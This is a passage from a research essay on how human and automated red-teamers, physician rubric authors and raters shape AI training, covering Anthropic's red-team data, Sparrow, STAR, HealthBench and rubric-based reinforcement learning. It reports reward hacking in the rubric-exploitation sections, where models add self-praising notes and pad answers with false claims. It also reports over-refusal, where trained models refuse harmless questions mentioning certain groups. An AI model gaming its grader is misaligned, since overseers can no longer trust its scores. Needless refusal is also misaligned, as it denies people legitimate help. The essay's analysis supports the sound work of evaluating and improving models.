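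Before each attack, the rater wrote a short description of the plan. The model generated two replies at every turn, and the rater continued with the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching bad output and produced pairs for training a reward model. At the end, raters scored their own success from 0 to 4. The scores clustered at the extremes, and raters reported success in about 35% of attacks.

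About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged some 620 attacks each, compared with about 28 for everyone else, so a prolific rater's interests counted about 22 times as much as another rater's. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a single template with a word or two changed. Ganguli and colleagues checked that prolific raters had not distorted their main results, which concern how hard each model was to attack, but the check did not cover which subjects appear in the dataset.

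To find out what people had tried, reviewers labeled 1,000 of the attacks, giving each up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but nonviolent behavior such as lying. Self-harm, child abuse, human trafficking and terrorism were less common. Many attacks fit none of the named topics and went under "other".

The researchers saw no attack that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned from Python programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but chose to be less prescriptive, and they admit that they don't know how prescriptive the instructions should be. Anthropic staff who attacked the models informally also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

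The attackers' demographics may explain some of these gaps. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. Because the data were anonymous, nobody can check whether people of different backgrounds tested for different harms.

### Whether an attack had succeeded

Three reviewers rated the success of each of the 1,000 attacks on the same scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

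Much of the disagreement probably came from the question, which was how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". The attackers' lack of knowledge may also have contributed. Some asked for technical help with weapons or drugs, and the researchers could not tell whether they knew enough chemistry to distinguish a dangerous answer from nonsense stated confidently.

Anthropic used the success ratings to measure how safe its models were. It trained its reward model on the attackers' choices between replies, which they made alone.

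### Sparrow: one rule at a time

DeepMind gave its attackers much narrower instructions in the same year. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes the training of Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of web search. The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. They drew on published research about harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer, but did not aim for a complete list.

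For each conversation, the rater saw one rule, tried to steer the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. Raters chose the topic and could skip a rule that upset them, but DeepMind had decided what counted as a failure. A rater who thought chatbots should give plain advice about savings still had to mark such advice as a violation.

Glaese and colleagues also tested how much the narrow instructions mattered. In 538 conversations, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Raters were more likely to get the model to break a given rule when DeepMind had assigned them that rule. Those with the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice from the model, though it was on their list, so mentioning a harm in the instructions may not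 be enough to get raters to test for it.

At least 19 of the conversations under the general rule (between 3% and 4%) exposed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. Specific rules are better for finding failures a developer has anticipated, but a developer who uses only specific rules will miss some others.

Specific rules also made judging more consistent. When new raters reviewed the conversations, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. This fits the experiment on hateful Twitter posts, in which detailed guidelines raised agreement. Raters still agreed poorly about subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

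DeepMind's data were also uneven, but the company had more control over the imbalance. It collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression, largely because it introduced the more harmful rules later and limited raters' exposure to them. After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of attacks. It improved on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical or legal advice.

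Glaese and colleagues suspect that a shortage of data contributed to these failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule against medical advice had 1,168 ratings, while the rules against threats and sexual aggression had far fewer and were not among the failures. They also suggest that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a medical answer, which seems a more plausible explanation for the failure on medical advice.

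### STAR: assigned targets and matched judges

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a later project at Google DeepMind, specified more of the attack and had people other than the attackers judge the conversations. Software assembled different instructions for each conversation, which assigned a rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and a situation to imitate, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The attacker still chose the topic, with suggestions available. In total, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations.

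Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. When an attack targeted a group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged conversations in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate verdict, and the researchers kept all three judgments.

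To test the matching, Weidinger and colleagues also had outsiders judge some of the conversations. Members of the targeted group found a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% versus 41%), but for stereotypes it was small enough to be chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Matching the attackers to the group did not significantly change how often they succeeded.

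| | Anthropic | Sparrow | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harm | The attacker | DeepMind, one rule at a time | Google DeepMind, by rule and sometimes by group |
| Who chose the topic | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker |
| Who judged the replies | The attacker | The attacker | Two other people, sometimes three |
| What they judged | Which reply was worse | Whether the model broke the rule | Whether the model broke the rule, with reasons |

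Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of about 4,000 conversations from each project into 20 clusters by subject. The three largest clusters held 52% of Anthropic's sample, mostly requests for help with malicious acts, sexually explicit writing and crime, and 56% of STAR's, mostly sexism, racism and medical questions. By this measure, STAR's coverage was no broader than Anthropic's despite its structured instructions, but its attacks were concentrated on the subjects its designers had chosen.

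Neither project's attacks closely resembled the failures that ordinary users reported. A cluster about advice and recommendations contained 30% of a sample of real conversations that users had flagged, but only about 1% of STAR's attacks and 0.5% of Anthropic's. The samples aren't strictly comparable, because users flag unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones. But a question about lending money to a gambling brother would probably belong in that cluster, and raters' values can affect the answers to such questions a good deal.

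### From an attack to a changed model

Suppose an attacker at Anthropic asks for a message to shame a sick colleague into coming to work. The model writes two versions, one cruel and one milder, and the attacker picks the cruel one as more harmful. Anthropic records the milder version as preferred, and the reward model learns to give it a higher score.

The attacker's question can then be reused during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues took prompts for this stage from the comparison data and added others that a model had written. The model in training writes a new answer to the question, and the reward model scores it. An attacker's choice of subject therefore affects what both the reward model and the assistant are trained on.

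In this example, neither reply was good, so the preferred message still shames the colleague. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that poor preferred replies were common in Anthropic's public data. They read about 4,200 of the replies recorded as less harmful and judged 44% of them harmful. Another 45% were harmless only because the model failed to give a meaningful answer. Only 12% refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.

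A reward model can learn something from two bad replies, since its training requires only a judgment of which is worse, but the pair contains no example of a good answer. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and after the first turn the attackers' choices had kept leading conversations toward worse behavior. The training data therefore included examples of what to avoid, but not of how a thoughtful assistant might talk someone out of a harmful plan.

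Anthropic partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also planned to have attackers choose the best reply in future, although in early trials some of them found it confusing to try to provoke harm and then reward the model for resisting.

DeepMind used raters' judgments of Sparrow to train a rule model, which reads a conversation together with the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it. On conversations held back from training, the rule model ranked a violating conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a single detector trained to cover all harms.

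For reinforcement learning, DeepMind put its judgments on a common scale and combined them:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule } i} - \text{penalties}$$

Here $R_{\text{preference}}$ comes from ordinary comparisons, each $R_{\text{rule } i}$ is higher when the model seems to follow rule $i$, and the penalties are for length and bad formatting. Every rule has the same weight in this formula. A rater might think threatening someone is much worse than claiming to have feelings, but they had no way to record this in the task.

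DeepMind also fine-tuned a version of the model on its replies from attacks in which it behaved well and broke no rule. These conversations provided the positive examples that Anthropic's attacks mostly lacked.

### What happens when nobody tests for a harm

Glaese and colleagues write the aim of reinforcement learning as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D,\; s \sim \pi}\,[R(s \mid c)]$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $c$ is a conversation so far, $s$ is the model's next statement and $D$ is the mix of conversations used in training. If no conversation in $D$ concerns scams against old people, such scams contribute nothing to the average, however badly the model handles them. The same is true of the reward model, which has no loss to reduce on a subject without comparisons.

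The model's behavior on that subject then depends on how it generalizes from other subjects. This can work well, because a model that has learned not to help with one kind of fraud may refuse to help with another, but a model can also generalize incorrectly.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on Anthropic's data. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-team attacks, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness conversations. The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions that differed only in the group they mentioned. A version of GPT-2 refused 92% of these questions when they mentioned African Americans and 88% when they mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Many of the attackers were presumably checking the model they attacked for prejudice, but training on their attacks produced a model that often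 refused harmless questions because they mentioned certain groups.

The researchers also removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained the models again. On a separate set of harmless questions, GPT-2's refusals fell from 34% to 23%. Its refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 61% to 49%, so the filtering made it less cautious in general. Another of the three models refused slightly more harmless questions after filtering. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches replies from a confused model. They also fine-tuned the models directly on the preferred replies, which probably taught the models to copy the many failed answers. Larger models may be better at distinguishing a mention of a group from an insult to it. Subject to these limits, the experiment is good evidence that the subjects attackers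 choose can affect how a model responds to people who never attack it.

Attackers can also miss a harm that shows up only across many conversations. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but a rater reading one chat cannot notice that a model rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists. On ambiguous questions from a test of social bias, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always giving the stereotyped answer, Sparrow's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning.

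### How far automation and specialists have replaced the crowd

In 2022, DeepMind was already using a language model to write some of Sparrow's provocative questions, on subjects its researchers had chosen. Cost was one reason to automate further. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, excluding engineers' pay. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) also attributes the growth of automation to manual work being expensive and slow, and describes hybrids in which people supervise automated attacks.

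By 2026, most published red-teaming methods were automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 works on automated red-teaming and 38 on manual exercises. These counts reflect researchers' attention but don't measure how many hours people still spend attacking models inside companies. Many companies publish little about their methods, so we can't conclude from the counts that crowd work has nearly disappeared.

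Researchers and practitioners have also called for red-teamers with particular knowledge. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that experts from many fields must supply the first examples and principles before an automated tool can work in a new area. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) goes further than STAR's matching by recruiting people who are targets of stereotypes and treating their experience as expertise. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) predicted that this labor would not soon be automated. That prediction still looks right for deciding what to test, but less so for producing the attacks.

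Automated attackers need instructions too, and Feffer and colleagues measured how much those instructions affect the results. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name different harms at different levels of detail. One language model used the rewritten instructions to carry out 22,500 attacks on four other models and on itself, and a further model judged the results. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. These estimates are rough because the study covered only three areas of harm and five models, but they suggest that a low rate of successful attacks can reflect what the attacker was looking for almost as much as how safe the model is.

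Automating red-teaming concentrates discretion over prompts in the few people who write the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's 324 human attackers did not all have the same blind spots, so one of them might think of a harm the researchers had missed, even though a few dozen people did most of the work. An automated attacker told to look for three harms can try thousands of variations on each without testing for a fourth.

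## Writing the grading criteria: physicians, other experts and rubrics

Whoever writes a rubric has the same kind of power over judging as whoever writes an automated attacker's instructions has over testing. A rubric is a list of criteria that a good response should meet, each weighted by importance. An expert such as a physician writes the list, usually for one prompt, and a language model checks responses to that prompt against it. The weighted total becomes a test score or a training reward, and the expert may never read the responses being scored.

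### From criteria to a number

Give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

A response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1, however many criteria there are. Faults have negative weights, so each one lowers the score.

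Suppose a user asks whether to worry about a three-day headache. Response A names the warning signs of something serious and advises seeing a doctor. Response B names the same signs in a reassuring tone but doesn't mention a doctor. Two experts write the same three criteria but weight them differently.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs | 5 | 5 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 4 | 2 |
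| Reassuring tone | 3 | 6 |
| Score of response A | 9/12 = 0.75 | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| Score of response B | 8/12 = 0.67 | 11/13 = 0.85 |

The experts want the same things from an answer, and they would agree about which criteria each response meets. Yet training on the first expert's rubric would push a model toward A, and training on the second's toward B. Nvidia's raters scored responses on five attributes, and its researchers decided how much each attribute counted. A rubric can let the expert decide how much each criterion counts, but the expert has to do so before seeing the responses.

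### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 as a test for finished models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company wanted the test to be hard enough to give developers an incentive to keep improving. Physicians' criteria could therefore influence models even if nobody trained directly on the criteria.

In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) count 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, from 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so the physicians mainly decided what an imaginary patient needed to hear. According to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*, they helped define the criteria, wrote rubrics and checked the grading model's verdicts against human judgment. The criteria have weights from −10 to +10.

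Most criteria each apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across 3,671 conversations, so each of these applies to more than 100 on average. OpenAI says at least two physicians validated this part of the benchmark.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, includes a version of *HealthBench*. The documentation for that version illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of starting insulin. A response earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for giving safety instructions, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for referring her to a doctor for the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

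A response that does all four good things but invents something scores 14/22, or 0.64. An honest response that only explains the need for insulin and refers her to a doctor scores 9/22, or 0.41. An expert who compared the two might well prefer the honest one. Fixed weights can therefore rank responses differently than the person who chose them would, because that person never had to consider this combination.

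According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria cover completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% quality of communication and 4% following instructions. Physicians who answered the questions themselves without AI scored only 0.13, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. The physicians probably scored low because they wrote short replies that left out most of the listed points, not because they knew so little of what other doctors expect from a chatbot. People asked to list what an answer should contain may list much more than they would include in one.

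### Where the physicians disagreed

To check the grading model, OpenAI had physicians grade responses against the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians decided whether a response met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases.

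Some physicians were consistently stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. This looks like an advantage over numerical scores, where a strict rater can lower every score. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of physician, criterion and response, or from physicians' own inconsistency. That inconsistency couldn't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice.

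Physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where other physicians had labeled the medical question itself uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% in cases with no uncertainty. When the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, the rate rose to 28.0%. A physician who doesn't know whether a patient is pregnant has to guess, and two physicians may guess differently. But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written conversations would not remove most of it.

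By subject, disagreement was highest on whether a response sought missing context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). OpenAI's researchers attributed disagreements partly to differences in risk tolerance and communication style. These differences could also lead one doctor to give a referral more weight than reassurance and another to give it less.

All these figures describe how physicians applied existing criteria. They don't show whether a second physician would have written the same criteria or chosen the same weights. The two experts in the headache example could agree on every verdict and still rank the responses in opposite orders.

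### What counts as a criterion

Developers restrict what rubric authors can write because a model has to be able to check each criterion. For the *AdvancedIF* benchmark (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), Meta had experts write 1,645 prompts containing many instructions, with up to 20 criteria per prompt. The criteria had to break the user's instructions into clear expectations that a grader could easily verify one at a time. For a request about hikes in the Ozarks, one expert's criteria included recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest and giving times in a set format.

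That expert had little discretion because the user had already decided what a good answer was. Meta also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, which would have required the expert to choose an interpretation.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to a model that writes rubrics. The model had to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Each criterion had to state in one sentence exactly what to look for, and a reader without expert knowledge had to be able to apply it. The model also had to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or pitfall.

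These instructions allow criteria about empathy and patient-centeredness, so the format can include values, but it favors qualities that a grader can recognize from the text. A rater comparing two replies about a user's gambling brother can prefer the one that seems wiser without being able to say why. A rubric author who values wisdom has to write a criterion such as "acknowledges that the user cares about the brother", which a model can meet with a stock sentence.

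Criteria also have to be worded correctly the first time. One pitfall criterion in the published medical data begins "Does not mention the risks", meaning the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. Gunjal and colleagues explain that pitfalls should be phrased as mistakes the response avoids, so meeting a pitfall criterion raises the reward. A grader that took this criterion literally would therefore reward a response for leaving out the risks.

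### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small Qwen model with rubrics as the only source of reward. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against the question's rubric, and reinforcement learning made responses like the best-scoring of the 16 more likely. The main experiments used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

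In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench itself and tested on 1,000 others, scoring the results with the physicians' criteria.

| Source of the reward in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Model's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Model's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
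| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics clearly outperformed an overall rating, so their criteria did influence the trained model. The model-written rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians', a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model-written rubrics also drew on clinical judgment, because the model made these checklists from reference answers that clinicians had approved.

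GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the model and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from fitting the model to that grader. The relative improvement over training on overall ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench, but about 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where this is much less of a concern.

The experiments also tested applying the same four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, to every question. These did worse than rubrics written for each question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places such fixed lists at one end of a range, along with the written principles of Constitutional AI, and question-specific rubrics further along. Whoever writes a fixed list influences every answer but has much less control over what any one answer contains.

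Meta went further by training models to do the experts' work. He et al. used thousands of expert-written rubrics to train a Llama 4 model to write new ones, then used experts' verdicts and justifications to train another copy to grade responses. The grader's agreement with experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Training with these two models raised the share of responses that met every criterion in the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%.

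A small amount of expert work can be enough to produce grading criteria for training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their verdicts. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as preserving the user's intent and being specific, and checked scores based on these criteria against experts' verdicts.

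A fixed grading model then scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion. The training set had about 79,000 questions and the model being trained produced eight rewrites of each, so the grader applied criteria based on 100 examples to some 630,000 rewrites. An odd preference that survived into the criteria would affect every reward, whereas a rater's odd preference in a pairwise comparison directly affects only one pair.

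Results improved by up to 6.7% over a simple pass-or-fail reward. The gain can't all be attributed to the experts, because the reward also included an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. The reward also gave partial credit, so there were fewer groups of rewrites with identical rewards, which provide nothing to learn from.

### Who decides when a model does the grading

Converting an expert's weights to a reward can erase differences between them. Gunjal and colleagues chose the number for each label themselves: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Their instructions class weights of both 3 and 4 as "important". The first expert's preference for response A in the headache example would therefore be lost, because both responses would score 1.7/2.4, or 0.71.

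A second method worked better in their experiments. The grading model received the whole rubric with its labels and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The expert still chose the criteria, but the model weighed them against one another. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score on HealthBench (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). This suggests that carefully chosen weights may have little effect, although individual answers can change even when a benchmark average stays the same.

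Meta's method had no weights. A response received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Responses A and B would both receive 0, and the experts' disagreement would have no effect on training. Any author could also block the reward for an otherwise excellent response by adding one minor criterion that it failed. He and colleagues found that this strict reward worked better than rewarding the share of criteria met, which reached only 53.6% on their benchmark. But the benchmark counts only perfect responses, so this result doesn't show that strictness is better where criteria conflict or vary in importance.

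The grader also has to interpret the criteria, so some of the expert's discretion passes to the grader, especially when a criterion requires judgment. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade reports from AI research tools against 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Using the same reports, criteria and weights, one gave OpenAI's tool an average score of 0.62 and the other gave it 0.77. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth.

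Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the person running the software chooses how that answer affects the score. Suppose the grader can't tell whether response A is reassuring. Under the first expert's weights, A scores 9/9 if the software skips that criterion and 9/12 if it counts the criterion as failed.

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that it was a competent grader, but it doesn't make the model a substitute for a group of physicians. When two physicians disagree, the grader has to side with one of them. If it has a tendency, such as accepting any mention of a doctor as a referral, that tendency affects how it grades every response in training, whereas different physicians' tendencies might partly cancel out.

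### How models exploit rubrics

Early in their experiments, He and colleagues saw the model exploit the rubrics by adding remarks about how perfectly its answers met the requirements. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, for example, it followed each joke with a note listing the instructions it had obeyed. A sensible teacher would not want these notes, but no expert had thought to prohibit them. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against strange additions such as self-evaluation and one against cut-off endings, and report that these solved the problem.

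In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate exploitation caused by a grader that wrongly accepts a criterion as met from exploitation caused by a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained small Qwen models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the model had just started to earn credit for and had three leading models check whether it deserved that credit.

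With the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader also hurt the HealthBench score, which peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. Under the stronger grader, the score was still rising at the end.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions:

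- In 36% of wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things.
- In 35%, the grader inferred a claim or reason that the response had not stated.
- In 29%, the grader accepted something related to the criterion but less specific or different.

These mistakes support limiting each criterion to one explicit point. A criterion such as "Names warning signs and explains when to seek help" lets a model earn undeserved credit by doing only one of the two.

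After medical training with the stronger grader, the three leading models still judged the trained model's responses better by the rubric but worse overall. They preferred its responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for conciseness, about one for relevance and nearly one for factual correctness.

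Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly specified what the model should include. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for truth or penalize unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or bore a reader. A model can then raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

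The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one model for each combination of settings. Their judges were also language models, but the same judges reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, so a simple difference in taste between judges is an unlikely explanation. Testing the proposed explanation directly would require training on the same rubrics with more weight on faults.

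### Criteria written by people and criteria written by models

The rubrics in that experiment came from an automatically generated collection, which put 8.6% of the weight on truth and unwanted content, compared with 22.5% in the rubrics HealthBench's physicians wrote. Human authors may be better at anticipating mistakes, though the physicians still put three quarters of the weight on things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on the physicians' rubrics, so it is unclear whether the difference in weighting would have prevented the decline in quality.

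"Expert rubrics" can therefore mean several things, and the expert's influence depends on which of them a developer used.

| Project | Who wrote the criteria used for scoring or training |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians |
| Rubrics as Rewards, main experiments | OpenAI models, from reference answers |
| AdvancedIF, training | A model taught with experts' rubrics |
| Vanguard's search project | Researchers, from experts' explanations of about 100 verdicts |
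| ARISE-RL | A model that learns alongside the one it tests |

The last project involves people the least. In *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Alibaba trained one model to write tasks and rubrics and another to solve the tasks, which involve research or planning with tools such as search. The author model must use a tool before writing criteria that depend on it, which helps keep it from inventing requirements. Its reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts succeed, because the solver learns most from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

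This worked well by the researchers' measures, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's average score across four benchmarks from 0.267 to 0.358. But the author model's reward depends only on using the tool, producing a valid format and setting the right difficulty. It gets the same reward for two equally difficult travel rubrics, even if one favors the cheapest route and the other the least tiring. Human experts calibrated the criteria for the researchers' own benchmarks, so their judgment was used more to evaluate the finished model than to train it.

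## Following rater values from label to trained model

A rater can have wide discretion and still not affect the finished model, if training discards or overrides what the rater recorded. Tests of finished models can't settle whether this happens. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to survey questions with opinion polls, and many researchers have since used similar methods. Such comparisons can show whose views a model's answers resemble, but not whether those views came from raters, the pretraining text or another model. To find that out, researchers have to examine a model at several points in its training, or train several models that differ in only one respect.

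### When a model's positions change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four pretrained models through training and saved copies at regular intervals. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each. The researchers had adapted the questions from prompts in the PRISM dataset, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

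Averaging over all answers on a topic gives a probability $v_s$ for each stance $s$. The drift during a stage of training is the difference

$$M_s = v_s(\text{after}) - v_s(\text{before})$$

so a rise in the neutral stance from 0.30 to 0.68 would be a drift of 0.38.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used two public datasets, neither of which was created to teach a model what to think about immigration. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, while Alpaca's questions and answers were both written by a model. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat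 items were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two preference datasets, one from Anthropic with choices by human raters and one called UltraFeedback with judgments by AI. They tried three algorithms. PPO is the usual form of reinforcement learning against a reward model. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the language model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. SimPO simplifies DPO by dropping the comparison with the starting model.

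After training on Anthropic's human choices, the model's support for abortion, the only topic plotted for that dataset, barely changed. The table shows how much support for three topics drifted after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion but not for climate change, where two of the three algorithms moved support further than Alpaca had moved it on immigration. DPO's figures are small, but they leave out a fall of 0.10 to 0.13 in neutrality, much of which went to opposition. Fine-tuning still produced the largest and fastest changes, but preference training changed more than style.

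Models wrote all the answers in the first stage, so no human demonstrator's values were involved. The experiment is evidence of how strongly fine-tuning can transmit whatever positions appear in the answers used for training. Solaiman and Dennison's results with eighty values-targeted answers suggest that text written by people can have the same effect.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored much alike on ethical dilemmas, needless refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming the same of other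 model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests also concern safe conduct, and two models that refuse the same dangerous requests can still give different advice about a gambling brother.

### Comparisons between responses that take the same side

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training changed so little because the chosen and rejected responses usually took the same position. They examined the two preference datasets and found that most pairs differed in length, tone or style but hardly at all in stance. Such pairs give raters little chance to express their values.

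To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs of responses that did differ. A large Qwen model wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers labeled the supportive response as preferred in some training runs and the opposing response as preferred in others.

The effect depended heavily on the algorithm. On immigration, PPO changed the small Llama model's support by 0.00 when support was the preferred stance and by −0.02 when opposition was. DPO moved the model 0.53 toward support but only partway toward opposition, a stance it had rarely taken after fine-tuning. SimPO raised support by 0.15. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. A developer's choice of algorithm and penalty can therefore determine whether a set of labels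 changes a model's position on immigration or barely affects it.

### From raters to reward models to chatbots

Buyl and colleagues looked for where raters' priorities get lost. They had already ranked 21 principles by their weight in raters' choices, both in Anthropic's harmlessness data and in PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained reward models on each dataset, used them to train chatbots, and ranked the principles again for each model.

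Their measure, the Kendall tau distance, is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. Twenty-one principles form 210 pairs, so if the rater and model rankings order 30 of them differently, the distance is 14.3%. Identical rankings have a distance of 0%, fully reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated rankings about 50% on average.
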